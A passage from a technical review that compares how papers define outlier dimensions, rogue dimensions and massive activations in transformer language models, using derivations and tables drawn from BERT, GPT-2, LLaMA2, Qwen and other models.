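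Under this rule, a scale far below the average also counts as extreme, so a dimension with a tiny $\gamma$ and a large $\beta$ could qualify even though it hardly varies.

The selected dimensions are specific to one trained copy of a model. Kovaleva and colleagues found that the BERT-base files from Google and from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, have outliers in different dimensions and with different signs. When they trained a BERT-medium themselves, only one dimension (417) had both weights extreme, compared with two in the published model.

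For ELECTRA, XLNet, BART and GPT-2, Kovaleva and colleagues disabled each dimension in turn and picked the few whose removal raised the loss most, instead of using the weight rule. GPT-2's layers don't end with LayerNorm, so there they disabled weights in the last matrix of each layer. In these four models, "outlier" therefore means a dimension whose removal damages the model, whatever its weights are. The weight rule can't be applied as written to LLaMA models, because their RMSNorm has no bias.

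### Magnitude or position

Kovaleva and colleagues tested whether the weights' extreme size matters alone or only in combination with their shared position. They set pairs of weights (one $\gamma$ and its $\beta$) to zero in BERT-base and measured the loss on hidden words in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The intact model has a loss of 2.30. The second row of the table comes from a separate experiment in the same paper.

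| Pairs set to zero | Loss with 12 pairs | Loss with 24 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs, anywhere in the model | 2.31 | 2.32 |
| One or two random ordinary dimensions, in every layer | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Pairs with the largest scales, anywhere | 2.72 | 2.74 |
| Pairs with the largest biases, anywhere | 3.21 | 3.42 |
| Outlier dimensions, in every layer | 3.32 (308), 2.44 (381) | 4.53 (both) |

They concluded that magnitude and position both matter, and that selecting by magnitude alone does much less damage. This holds with 24 pairs, where 4.53 is well above 3.42, but mostly fails with 12. Removing the twelve largest biases hurts almost as much as removing dimension 308 and far more than removing dimension 381, which the rule also counts as an outlier.

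The comparison is also weak because the largest biases in the model may well belong to dimension 308, which would make the fourth row partly a repeat of the fifth. A cleaner test would compare weights in a single dimension with weights of the same size scattered over many dimensions.

They also disabled both outlier dimensions in only some of the layers. Disabling them in just the first or just the last layer had almost no effect. Disabling them in the last two layers raised the loss to 2.67, and the loss kept growing as they included earlier layers. This supports the requirement that an outlier dimension span many layers, but it doesn't show whether the loss grew because the disabled weights share a position across layers or because there were more of them.

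### Adding damage to the definition

Puccetti and colleagues call the original definition "not entirely formal". Their footnote describes the outliers as lying "within" two or three standard deviations of the mean, which, taken literally, would select the ordinary dimensions. They also required five times more damage on MNLI, because some dimensions with extreme weights were harmless.

If the comparison is with a random dimension, a fivefold threshold is very low. Removing one random dimension left BERT-base's MNLI accuracy at 84.5%, the same as the intact model's to one decimal place. The loss was therefore less than 0.1 points, which puts the threshold below half a point. For comparison, accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.2 points between training runs. Dimensions 308 and 381 far exceed the threshold, with losses of 3.1 and 11.3 points. But the threshold does little to separate moderately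 harmful dimensions from very harmful ones.

The choice of task matters more than the factor. MNLI can't be used to test a vision transformer, so Puccetti and colleagues used CIFAR-100, which requires sorting images into 100 categories. Removing dimension 187 lowered the model's score by two points on CIFAR-100 but didn't lower it on the easier CIFAR-10, which has ten categories. The same dimension, with the same weights, would therefore count as an outlier on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10.

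They also did not apply the requirement strictly. In a BERT-base trained from a different random initialization, they list dimensions 218 and 674 as outliers, although removing 674 alone did not clearly produce the expected drop. They seem to have listed 674 because of its weights.

### Contribution to cosine similarity

Timkey and van Schijndel approached the problem from a different side. Earlier work had found that two random words look almost identical to GPT-2 if one compares their vectors by cosine similarity. They wanted to know whether the whole vector causes this or only a few dimensions. Cosine similarity is a sum over dimensions, so each dimension's part is easy to separate:

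$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} CC_i(u,v), \qquad CC_i(u,v) = \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

They averaged $CC_i$ over 500,000 random pairs of tokens, drawn from an 85,000-token sample of Wikipedia, and divided by the average cosine similarity to get the share of the similarity that dimension $i$ contributes. They ranked the dimensions separately for each layer and called those with the largest shares rogue dimensions, without setting a cutoff.

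A single dimension accounts for 99.0% of the average similarity in layer 10 of XLNet and 99.6% in layer 11. In the last layer, where dimension 667 has a mean of 180, the share is 97.3%. For comparison, the top dimension accounts for about 3% in Word2Vec and 10% in GloVe, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector.

A short derivation shows what this ranking measures. If $u$ and $v$ come independently from the same collection of tokens, the average of a product is the product of the averages:

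$$E[CC_i] = E\!\left[\frac{u_i}{\|u\|}\right] E\!\left[\frac{v_i}{\|v\|}\right] = \left(E\!\left[\frac{u_i}{\|u\|}\right]\right)^2$$

So a dimension's score is the square of its mean, after scaling every vector to length 1. Variance doesn't appear.

A dimension that spikes at only one token gets a very low cosine score, however large the spike. Suppose a dimension is huge at the first token of each 128-token input and close to zero everywhere else. After each token's vector is scaled to length 1, the dimension's value at the first token can't exceed 1, so its mean can't exceed about 1/128 and its score can't exceed about 0.00006. Before scaling, a spike of 1,000 would give the dimension a variance of about 7,750. The dimension would therefore rank near the top by variance but near the bottom by cosine contribution.

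The name "rogue dimension" has nevertheless come to suggest high variance. Timkey and van Schijndel write that these dimensions lie far from the origin and also have "disproportionately high variance", but their ranking tests only for the first property. When they plot the values of rogue dimensions to see which tokens produce those values, they instead select the dimension with the highest variance in each layer.

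*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) explains the dominance by variance, because a direction with a large share of the variance dominates the inner product and therefore the cosine. The paper reports that GPT-2 has 41% of its variance in one coordinate and that two random sentences have an average cosine of 0.996. If variance here means spread around the mean, the 41% can't explain the 0.996. When vectors are spread symmetrically around zero, their average cosine is zero even if one coordinate holds all the variance. An average of 0.996 requires a mean far from zero. The paper's main result doesn't depend on why the dimension dominates. Across text encoders, its measure of rogue-dimension dominance has a correlation of 0.898 with how much other similarity measures improve on cosine.

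### What makes cosine similarity vary

Timkey and van Schijndel ran a second test to find out whether the rogue dimensions also drive the differences in similarity between pairs. They removed the top one, three or five dimensions from every vector, recomputed the cosine similarities, and correlated the new values with the old ones. The squared correlation, $r^2$, is the share of the original variation that the remaining dimensions can explain. A low $r^2$ means that the removed dimensions drove the differences between pairs.

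| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share of top dimension | Share of top three | $r^2$ without top one | $r^2$ without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 80.9% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| BERT, 12 | 0.370 | 68.6% | 69.6% | 0.213 | 0.214 |
| RoBERTa, 11 | 0.696 | 66.6% | 94.9% | 0.591 | 0.319 |
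| RoBERTa, 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| XLNet, 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 97.8% | 0.028 | 0.024 |

The top dimensions are clearly not constant. In BERT's layer 11, removing one dimension of 768 leaves only 5% of the original variation explained. A large share doesn't always go with a large effect, though. The top dimension in GPT-2's last layer supplies 76% of the average similarity, and yet the other dimensions still explain 82% of the variation without it. (The paper's figures for five dimensions match those for three to the third decimal in every transformer layer, which may be a copying error.)

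It is tempting to read a low $r^2$ as proof of high variance, but a large mean can produce the same result. If vector lengths are roughly equal, what matters is how much the product $u_i v_i$ varies between pairs. For a dimension with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$\mathrm{var}(u_i v_i) = (\mu^2 + \sigma^2)^2 - \mu^4 = 2\mu^2\sigma^2 + \sigma^4$$

The first term multiplies the variance by the squared mean. For example, 767 ordinary, independent dimensions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 together contribute 767 to the variation of the inner product. An added dimension with standard deviation 2 contributes 16, or 2% of the total, if its mean is 0, but 816, or 52%, if its mean is 10. Its variance is four times the ordinary one in both cases, so whether it dominates depends on its mean.

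(The formula breaks down when one dimension makes up nearly all of a vector's length, as in XLNet. The other dimensions of its last layer have a standard deviation of 0.77, which adds about 460 to the squared length, against 32,400 from a value of 180. If dimension 667 stayed at 180, it would contribute 0.986 to every cosine. It actually contributes 0.860 on average. By the squared-mean formula, that would fit a dimension that drops to nearly zero at about one token in fifteen.)

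Euclidean distance helps separate the effect of a dimension's mean from that of its variance, because the mean cancels out. For two independent tokens, the expected value of $(u_i - v_i)^2$ is $2\sigma_i^2$. In an appendix, Timkey and van Schijndel repeated their test with this distance, this time removing the dimensions with the highest variance. In BERT's last layer, the remaining dimensions still explained 99.0% of the variation in distance. No dimension in that layer has enough variance to dominate distances, including the one that dominates cosine similarity, which owes much of that influence to its mean.

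GPT-2's middle layers show the opposite case. In layer 8, removing the three highest-variance dimensions leaves less than 1% of the variation in distance explained. Removing the three dimensions with the largest cosine shares leaves 80% of the variation in cosine similarity. First-token spikes could explain this. About 1.6% of random pairs contain exactly one first token, and a huge spike would make those distances enormous while barely affecting the average cosine. (The published results for RoBERTa and XLNet are identical for distance and for cosine in every layer, so at least one set is probably a copying error.)

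Subtracting the mean vector brings the average cosine down to about zero, but in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, one to three dimensions still drove the differences between pairs. Timkey and van Schijndel describe the variance of these dimensions as exceptionally high, which is accurate here. Their remedy also divides each dimension by its standard deviation, so it removes the influence of both the mean and the variance.

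### Five times the average variance

Rudman and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on five binary classification tasks, using four random seeds per task, which gave 20 copies of each model. For each copy, they computed one vector per sentence in the validation data and checked which dimensions met their variance rule.

Across all 20 runs, 62 different dimensions qualified at least once in BERT, 60 in ALBERT, 24 in DistilBERT and 64 in RoBERTa, but only 8 in GPT-2 and 4 in Pythia-70M. A model may have had fewer in any single run. None of Pythia-70M's four, for example, qualified in more than 70% of runs. Even so, BERT's 62 is far more than the two dimensions that the LayerNorm rule selects in BERT-base.

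GPT-2 has a low count even though its most variable dimension has a variance of about 3,512, against 4.87 in BERT. That dimension alone raises the average over GPT-2's 768 dimensions to at least 4.6, and the cutoff to at least 23. BERT's most variable dimension would fall far below that cutoff. Under a rule based on the average, an extreme outlier can raise the cutoff above moderate ones, so the number of outliers can fall when the largest one grows.

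At width 768, a dimension with five times the average variance has only 0.65% of the total. At most 153 dimensions could pass at once, since any more would need over 100% of the variance. The rule can therefore select anything from one dominant dimension to a sizeable group of moderately variable ones.

The variance of sentence vectors also differs from the variance of tokens. Token variance includes differences both between and within sentences, while using one vector per sentence keeps at most the differences between them. If that vector comes from a fixed position such as the last token, a dimension that spikes only at the first token shows no spike.

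Fine-tuning can also increase a dimension's variance. Suppose that training for a two-way task moves a dimension to an average of $a$ for one answer and $-a$ for the other, with a standard deviation of $s$ within each group. If both answers are equally common, the total variance is $a^2 + s^2$. Learning to separate the answers adds the $a^2$, which can push the dimension over the threshold. High variance and usefulness for the task are therefore not independent in a fine-tuned model, and this affects how to interpret the finding that a dimension's variance predicts how well a model can do the task using that dimension alone.

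### How "5 times" changed its meaning

The table sets the variance rule of Rudman and colleagues beside the two earlier definitions to which they credit it.

| Paper | Wording | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Kovaleva and colleagues | "both of these weights are at least 3σ from the mean" | The $\gamma$ and $\beta$ of one dimension with those of the other dimensions in its layer |
| Puccetti and colleagues | "at least 5x more damaging effect on accuracy" | Accuracy lost on MNLI without the dimension, presumably with the loss without an ordinary one |
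| Rudman and colleagues | "variance is at least 5x larger than the average variance" | How much one dimension varies between sentences with the average over all dimensions |

The 2022 and 2023 definitions both use a factor of five, but the 2022 definition applies it to lost accuracy and the 2023 definition to variance. The 2021 definition has no factor of five. It uses the standard deviation of the LayerNorm weights across dimensions. The variance in the 2023 definition measures how one dimension differs between inputs, which can't be determined from the LayerNorm weights alone.

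A dimension with extreme LayerNorm weights doesn't necessarily have five times the average variance either. Suppose the scales in a layer average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A dimension three standard deviations above the mean has $\gamma = 0.95$. If its normalized values vary as much as those of other dimensions, its variance is $(0.95/0.80)^2$, or 1.4 times the typical variance. For the scale alone to raise the variance to five times the typical level, $\gamma$ would have to be $\sqrt{5}$, or 2.2, times its typical value. A dimension three standard deviations below the mean would have less variance than usual. The bias, which decided the selection in three of the BERT models, doesn't affect the variance.

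Some dimensions may well meet all three criteria. But a result about high-variance dimensions in fine-tuned sentence vectors doesn't necessarily hold for dimensions with extreme LayerNorm weights, and readers can't tell from the citation that this needs checking.

### "High-variance" outliers in a 2026 paper

The change of meaning continues in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, where Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) write that transformers can contain a few "high-variance" outlier dimensions, citing Puccetti and colleagues and Dettmers and colleagues. Neither source selects dimensions by variance. If the most common outlier in Dettmers and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter model has a mean of −40 and a standard deviation of about 7, about 97% of its mean square comes from its mean and the rest from its variance.

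For Chakraborty and colleagues, variance is the right thing to worry about. They compare eight open models by how many directions the hidden states make use of. One of their measures is the participation ratio,

$$PR = \frac{1}{K}\,\frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

where the $\lambda_k$ are the variances along the principal directions of the hidden states and $K$ is their number. Without the factor $1/K$, it gives the number of directions that would share the variance if they shared it equally. They subtract the mean first, so a constant dimension drops out, whatever its size. A high-variance dimension does not. If one dimension holds a share $p$ of the variance, the number of directions can't exceed $1/p^2$, however wide the model is.

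They measured that share on 2,048 token vectors from 100 prompts. The largest dimension holds about 9% of the variance on average (1% to 17% across the eight models), and the top five together hold about 19% (4% to 31%). Even at a width of 1,000, a dimension with 1% of the variance has ten times the average, so every model's largest dimension very probably meets Rudman and colleagues' criterion. A share of 9% limits the number of directions to 123, and 17% limits it to 35. These dimensions are less dominant than the one with 41% in GPT-2, but large enough to affect the measure.

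Chakraborty and colleagues checked for this by clipping the five highest-variance dimensions at three standard deviations and recomputing their measures. The order of the models did not change, and they concluded that outlier dimensions don't drive their results.

Clipping at three standard deviations is a limited check because it affects only some kinds of outlier. If a dimension follows a normal distribution, clipping leaves 99.5% of its variance in place, whatever its standard deviation. If a dimension is 316 at one token in 1,000 and zero elsewhere, its standard deviation is 10, and clipping reduces the spike to about 30 and removes about 99% of the variance. The check therefore rules out an effect of rare spikes on the models' ranking, but not an effect of dimensions that vary widely at all tokens, which "high-variance" most naturally describes. Removing the five dimensions, or dividing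 each by its standard deviation, would have tested for both effects.

The 9% figure also depends on the layer. The paper measures the last layer unless it states otherwise. In the middle layers of all eight models, the participation ratio falls to its lowest possible value, so nearly all the variance lies in one direction. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that the middle layers condense the input into abstract signals.

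A spike at the first token could produce the same result. In the LLaMA2-7B hidden state that Sun and colleagues tabulated, the largest magnitude is 2,622 and the median is 0.2. If a value of 2,622 occurs once in every 100 tokens, its dimension has a variance of about 68,000. If ordinary values are normally distributed with a median magnitude of 0.2, their variance is about 0.09 per dimension, or about 360 across 4,096 dimensions. The spike would then account for 99.5% of the total variance. LLaMA2-7B is not one of the eight models, but if they have similar spikes in their middle layers, one token in a hundred would be enough to make the whole hidden state look one-dimensional.

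## Multiples of the median and massive activations

The value of 2,622 in LLaMA2-7B is an example of what Sun and colleagues call a massive activation. Their rule, which they describe as "loose but broad", applies to one number at a time. An activation is massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude of its hidden state:

$$|h_{\ell,t,j}| > 100 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{|h_{\ell,t,j}|}{\mathrm{median}_{s,i}\,|h_{\ell,s,i}|} \gtrsim 1000$$

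The median covers every token $s$ and every dimension $i$ in the layer's output. The rule selects a pair of token $t$ and dimension $j$, not a whole dimension, so a dimension with a massive activation at the first token may have an ordinary value at the second.

### Where massive activations occur

The table shows the five largest magnitudes that Sun and colleagues found in one hidden state of each of three models. The multiples of the median, in brackets, are approximate because the paper rounds the medians.

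| | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Largest | 2,622 (13,100) | 1,264 (3,200) | 7,100 (23,700) |
| Second | 1,547 (7,700) | 781 (2,000) | 5,296 (17,700) |
| Third | 802 (4,000) | 51 (130) | 1,014.5 (3,400) |
| Fourth | 477.3 (2,400) | 50.5 (130) | 467.8 (1,600) |
| Fifth | 156.9 (780) | 47.1 (120) | 302.8 (1,000) |

For a short sentence, LLaMA2-7B's hidden state has about 40,000 activations, of which at most four are massive. They lie in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. A text with no full stop or newline has only two, both at the first token. The largest value is about 1.7 times the second, and the third is about 1.7 times the fourth, so the two tokens probably have the same pattern at different strengths.

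Sun and colleagues sort language models into three groups by which tokens have massive activations. In LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2, only the first token does. In LLaMA2-7B and its chat version, the first full stop or newline does too. In LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, massive activations also occur at other punctuation and at words with little meaning, such as "and" or "of". Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, found models that fit none of these groups. Falcon-7B and two Gemma 3 models have massive activations at words such as "polished" and "cold".

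The values appear abruptly in the LLaMA2 models, in the output of layer 2 in the 7B model, layer 4 in the 13B and layer 9 in the 70B. In the 7B model they shrink after layer 30. An, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, traced how the values appear and disappear. In the MLP of the second layer, unusually large weights give a few neurons extreme outputs, and the down-projection writes these outputs into dimensions 1415 and 2533. In the final layers, values of the opposite sign gradually cancel the extreme values in those dimensions.

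Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, explain that one fixed channel in the input to the MLP determines which tokens receive a spike. When the channel's value at a token is high enough (or low enough, depending on the model), the MLP's output approaches a mixture of a few columns of the down-projection matrix. Those columns already contain the large values, so they determine which dimension spikes.

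Some newer models don't have this sudden rise. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* reports an early jump and a long plateau in Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS, but a gradual increase with depth in Qwen3.5 and Gemma, often peaking in the later layers. The results also depend on where a study measures activations. Raman and colleagues use the same rule but also measure activations inside the layers, and they report the first massive activations in the MLP of the first layer.

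### Rarity is not part of the rule

Sun and colleagues describe massive activations as extremely rare, but their rule doesn't limit how many tokens can have one. Suppose one of 4,096 dimensions has a value of 1,000 at every token, while the median is 0.2. That dimension contributes only one of the 4,096 activations at each token, so it barely moves the median, and every token has a massive activation. The same dimension would also pass a test for constant large dimensions.

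Sun and colleagues do not seem to intend this. They report no massive activations in MAE ViT-L, an image model in which dimension 927 is large at all tokens. Either that dimension's values fall below the cutoffs, or the researchers excluded it because it is large everywhere.

Some later papers use "massive activations" to mean whole dimensions. Mao and colleagues define them as "a small number of hidden channels" with very large magnitudes. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes massive activations in every token's vector in the Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 models. It also uses the term for ResNet18, an image model that has no tokens. A result about "massive activations" may therefore concern a spike at the first token or a dimension that is large throughout the text.

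### Weak points of the cutoffs

The word "about" makes some cases ambiguous. The fifth value in LLaMA2-7B is 156.9, roughly 780 times the median, and Sun and colleagues do not count it as a massive activation. But a median printed as 0.2 could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, so the true multiple could be anywhere from about 630 to 1,050.

The multiple also depends as much on the median as on the maximum. Owen and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model in several ways to see which would remove massive activations. "KV bias" adds a learned key and value to each attention head, "TVR" rescales the weights during training, and "DyT" replaces the normalization layers with a squashing function. Each multiple in the table is the paper's maximum divided by its median.

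| Training | Largest magnitude | Median | Multiple | Owen and colleagues' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,416 | 0.8 | 1,770 | Present |
| KV bias | 1,512 | 3.1 | 490 | Present |
| TVR | 235 | 0.2 | 1,175 | Present, but smaller |
| KV bias and TVR | 158 | 0.7 | 230 | Removed |
| DyT | 47 | 1.8 | 26 | Removed |

TVR reduced the peak to a sixth of its original size, but the median fell as well, so the model still has massive activations. Adding KV bias lowered the multiple from 1,175 to about 230. Most of that drop comes from the background, which grew by a factor of 3.5, while the peak shrank by only a third. KV bias alone gives a multiple of 490, which fails the rule even though the paper marks the activations as still present. (The maximum and the median could come from different layers, which would explain the mismatch.)

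The floor of 100 is an absolute number, so it has the same weakness as Dettmers and colleagues' threshold of 6.0. In a pre-LN model, one could multiply the embeddings, and everything the layers add to them, by 1/30. The model would still compute the same function, because the normalization steps would undo the scaling, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B would drop from 2,622 to 87 and no longer count as massive, even though it would still be the same multiple of the median.

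The floor of 100 rarely changes which activations qualify, though. If the median is 0.1 or more, any activation at 1,000 times the median is already at least 100. The median is above 0.1 in all three of Sun and colleagues' examples.

Whether a model has massive activations depends partly on the coordinates in which its developers store it, because a rotation can bring activations below both cutoffs. RMSNorm divides by a quantity that depends only on the length of the vector, which rotation preserves. After moving the learned gains into the next matrices, one can therefore rotate the entire residual stream and adjust the weights to keep the model's output the same. Suppose the first token of LLaMA2-7B has activations of both 2,622 and 1,547. A Hadamard rotation divides each by 64 and adds or subtracts the results in every dimension, which gives magnitudes of about 65 or 17. Both are below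 100, and 65 is only about 325 times the median before the rotation.

### Removing the cutoffs or replacing the median

Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, studied nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at many points in training. They argue that the floor of 100 doesn't suit small models, because the largest values in Pythia-14M stand out clearly but stay well below it. Even without the floor, this model would not qualify, because its largest activation is only 83 times the median, compared with 2,350 times in the 1.4B model and 3,200 times in the 12B model.

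They therefore use neither cutoff and instead track the ratio of the largest activation to the median in each layer. The ratio makes models of different sizes comparable, but it no longer gives a yes-or-no answer, since every layer has a largest activation. As a baseline, the largest of a million normally distributed values would be about seven times the median, so a ratio of 83 is still unusually large.

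The large ratios are absent at the start of training. In the middle layers, they grow roughly logarithmically with the number of steps until training ends. In many of the first and last layers, they peak within the first 60,000 of 143,000 steps and then fall. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues describe this fall as massive activations shrinking, but the ratio could also fall because the median grows.

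An and colleagues replace the median with the mean magnitude, keep the factor of 1,000, and drop the floor. Outliers raise the mean much more than the median, especially in short texts, so the rule is stricter for those texts. In the LLaMA2-7B example, the four massive activations add up to about 5,450, which raises the mean over 40,000 activations by 0.14. If the other values are normally distributed, their mean magnitude is about 0.24, so the threshold is around 370. In a text of 4,096 tokens, the same four values hardly affect the mean, and the threshold falls to about 240. The four activations pass in both cases, but an activation of 300 would pass only in the long text.

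An and colleagues also apply the factor of 1,000 to weights, to the inputs of the down-projection and to attention. For attention, they add up what each token receives from all tokens and compare this total with the average over tokens. Each token distributes a total attention of 1, so the average received is also 1, and no token in a text of $L$ tokens can receive more than $L$. No token can therefore be an attention outlier in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer. In a text of 2,000 tokens, an outlier would have to receive over half of all attention.

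Other papers drop the comparison with typical values. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) measures the largest coordinate and the largest token norm (the length of a token's vector) in Pythia-410M, with and without an added gate in its attention. The largest coordinate is 17,536 in the ordinary model (at the first token in layer 8) and 378 in the gated one. That is still above 100, so under Sun and colleagues' rule the gated model would have a massive activation if its median were below about 0.38.

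### Newer models that fail the rule

Owen and colleagues applied the rule to 18 models and found that OLMo-2-7B had no massive activations. Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B had them only when the text began with the special start marker these models expect. Sun and colleagues leave this marker out by default, which doesn't change where massive activations appear in LLaMA2-7B and 13B.

The three Gemma models stop working normally without the marker. Perplexity on WikiText rises from 8 to 57 in Gemma-2-2B, from 6 to 123 in Gemma-2-9B, and from 6 to over 300 million in Gemma-7B. The absence of massive activations under this condition is therefore weak evidence about ordinary use.

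*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* tested 24 newer models on 5,000 texts, and 20 passed. The paper attributes its rule to Sun and colleagues, but it compares each activation with the median over the dimensions of the same token, instead of the median over the whole hidden state. (It also describes Dettmers and colleagues' fixed cutoff of 6.0 as a "6σ rule".)

The change matters because tokens with a spike often have a larger background than other tokens. The paper also lists the cutoff for the top 10% of magnitudes, which seems to cover all tokens in the layer. The layer's median can't be higher than this cutoff, so dividing the peak by the cutoff gives a lower bound on the multiple as Sun and colleagues define it. The table shows the four models that failed and two that the paper marks as passing although their listed multiples are below 1,000.

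| Model | Result in the paper | Peak | Median at the peak token | Multiple | Top 10% begins at | Minimum multiple for the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Fails | 7,968 | 13.9 | 573 | 1.37 | 5,800 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Fails | 122 | 2.20 | 55 | 6.28 | 19 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Fails | 956 | 3.42 | 280 | 5.48 | 170 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Fails | 132 | 0.719 | 180 | 0.595 | 220 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Passes | 167 | 0.225 | 740 | 0.445 | 375 |
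| gemma-2-2b | Passes | 2,992 | 50.5 | 59 | 2.34 | 1,280 |

If the top-10% figures cover the whole layer, Qwen2.5-1.5B easily passes the original rule and failed the paper's version only because the paper used a different median. The listed figures for gemma-2-2b also fail the paper's version but pass the original. The model may have passed on a different token or layer than the one in the table.

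The three Qwen3.5 models that failed probably fail the original rule too. If values are normally distributed, the top 10% of magnitudes begins at about 2.4 times the median magnitude. The median in Qwen3.5-9B would then be about 2.2, and the peak about 430 times that. The largest value in Qwen3.5-0.8B comes from the output of the final normalization step, which is not part of the residual stream.

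The paper uses the largest magnitude as its main measure because the yes-or-no result poorly predicts the range of values a quantizer must cover. Qwen3.5-27B passes with a largest activation of only about 1,850 in any layer (the 167 in the table comes from a single layer), while Qwen2.5-1.5B fails with a peak about four times as large.

### Medians over dimensions and over token norms

The top-1% rule of Macocco and colleagues takes the median of each last-layer dimension over 50,000 inputs. This median describes the candidate dimension, whereas the median used by Sun and colleagues describes the background. Spikes at fewer than half of the inputs have little effect on the candidate's median, however large they are. If the median is taken over signed values, the rule could also miss a dimension that is near −20 and 20 equally often, even though it is large at every input.

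The threshold is also far lower. In the LLaMA2-7B hidden state, the top 1% begins at 1.1, or 5.5 times the median. Macocco and colleagues found between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions in the last layer of each of their eight models. When they applied An and colleagues' rule to the same layers, they found no massive activations.

*Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies image-generation models whose tokens represent patches of an image. It calls a token an outlier if its norm is more than twice the median token norm. Because this rule uses the norm of the whole token, it selects a row of the table without identifying any dimension.

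| Source | What the rule tests | Comparison | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | One activation | Median magnitude over all tokens and dimensions | About 1,000 times, and above 100 |
| *Measuring Maximum Activations* | One activation | Median magnitude over the dimensions of one token | Over 1,000 times, and above 100 |
| Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues | Largest activation in a layer | Median magnitude over all tokens and dimensions | None |
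| An and colleagues | One activation | Mean magnitude over the whole table | 1,000 times |
| Macocco and colleagues | Median of one dimension over inputs | All magnitudes in the layer | Top 1% |
| Wu and colleagues | Norm of one token | Median token norm | 2 times |

The factors of 2 and 1,000 are not directly comparable, because the first applies to a norm, which combines all the dimensions, and the second to a single value. In a model of width 4,096 whose ordinary values are normally distributed with a median magnitude of 0.2, an ordinary token has a norm of about 19. A single value of 33, only 165 times the median magnitude, is enough to double that norm. A value at 1,000 times the median would raise it to more than ten times its usual size.

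A token can also be an outlier under Wu and colleagues' norm rule without any spike, if all its values are a little over twice as large as usual. If a dimension stays at 1,000 at every token, every token has a massive activation, but none is an outlier under the norm rule because all the norms are about equal. An advantage of the norm rule is that rotating the hidden state doesn't affect it.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Wu and colleagues also use a fixed cutoff, excluding tokens with a norm above 100 from the loss to test whether a few extreme tokens were harming training. This removed 0.1% of tokens and made the generated images slightly worse, raising FID, an error score for image quality, from 5.89 to 6.06. In another image encoder, SigLIP2-So400, the outlier tokens formed two groups by norm. A single round of filtering removed only the more extreme group, so Wu and colleagues had to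 repeat the search to find the other.

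## Kurtosis and max-to-median ratios

A multiple of the median describes one activation at a time, while kurtosis summarizes a whole set of values in one score. The score rises when a few values account for most of the squared magnitude. It needs no cutoff, and doubling every value doesn't change it. The best-known claims about why outliers form, including the claim that the Adam optimizer causes them, rely largely on kurtosis.

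### From 3 to the number of dimensions

For $d$ values with mean $\mu$,

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^2\right)^2}$$

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Some papers subtract this baseline and report "excess kurtosis", as *KurTail* (2025) explains, so a 0 in one paper can match a 3 in another. If one of $d$ entries is $a$ and the others are zero, the numerator of kurtosis is about $a^4/d$ and the denominator is about $a^4/d^2$, so the kurtosis is about $d$, whatever the size of $a$.

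Real vectors fall between these cases. Suppose one dimension holds a share $p$ of the vector's squared magnitude and the rest follow a normal distribution around zero. The kurtosis is then about

$$d\,p^2 + 3(1-p)^2$$

Kurtosis barely distinguishes a very large outlier from one ten times as large. At width 4,096, with ordinary values that have a standard deviation of 1, a single value of 10 raises kurtosis from 3 to only 5.2. A value of 64, which accounts for half the total squared magnitude, raises it to about 1,025. A value of 1,000 raises it to about 4,063, but a value of 10,000 adds only about 33 more.

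Kurtosis also falls as the number of outlier dimensions grows. If $k$ equally large dimensions dominate a vector of $d$ dimensions, its kurtosis is about $d/k$. With $d = 4{,}096$, going from one such dimension to six lowers kurtosis from about 4,096 to 683.

The upper limit makes models of different widths harder to compare. The table shows averages over layers for the GPT-2 models that Kaul and colleagues trained with Adam and ordinary attention.

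| Parameters | Width | Kurtosis, first token | As share of width | Kurtosis, later tokens | As share of width | Largest activation, later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60M | 512 | 314 | 61% | 78 | 15% | 267 |
| 130M | 768 | 515 | 67% | 142 | 18% | 1,015 |
| 350M | 1,024 | 820 | 80% | 162 | 16% | 3,801 |
| 1.4B | 2,048 | 1,657 | 81% | 352 | 17% | 7,051 |

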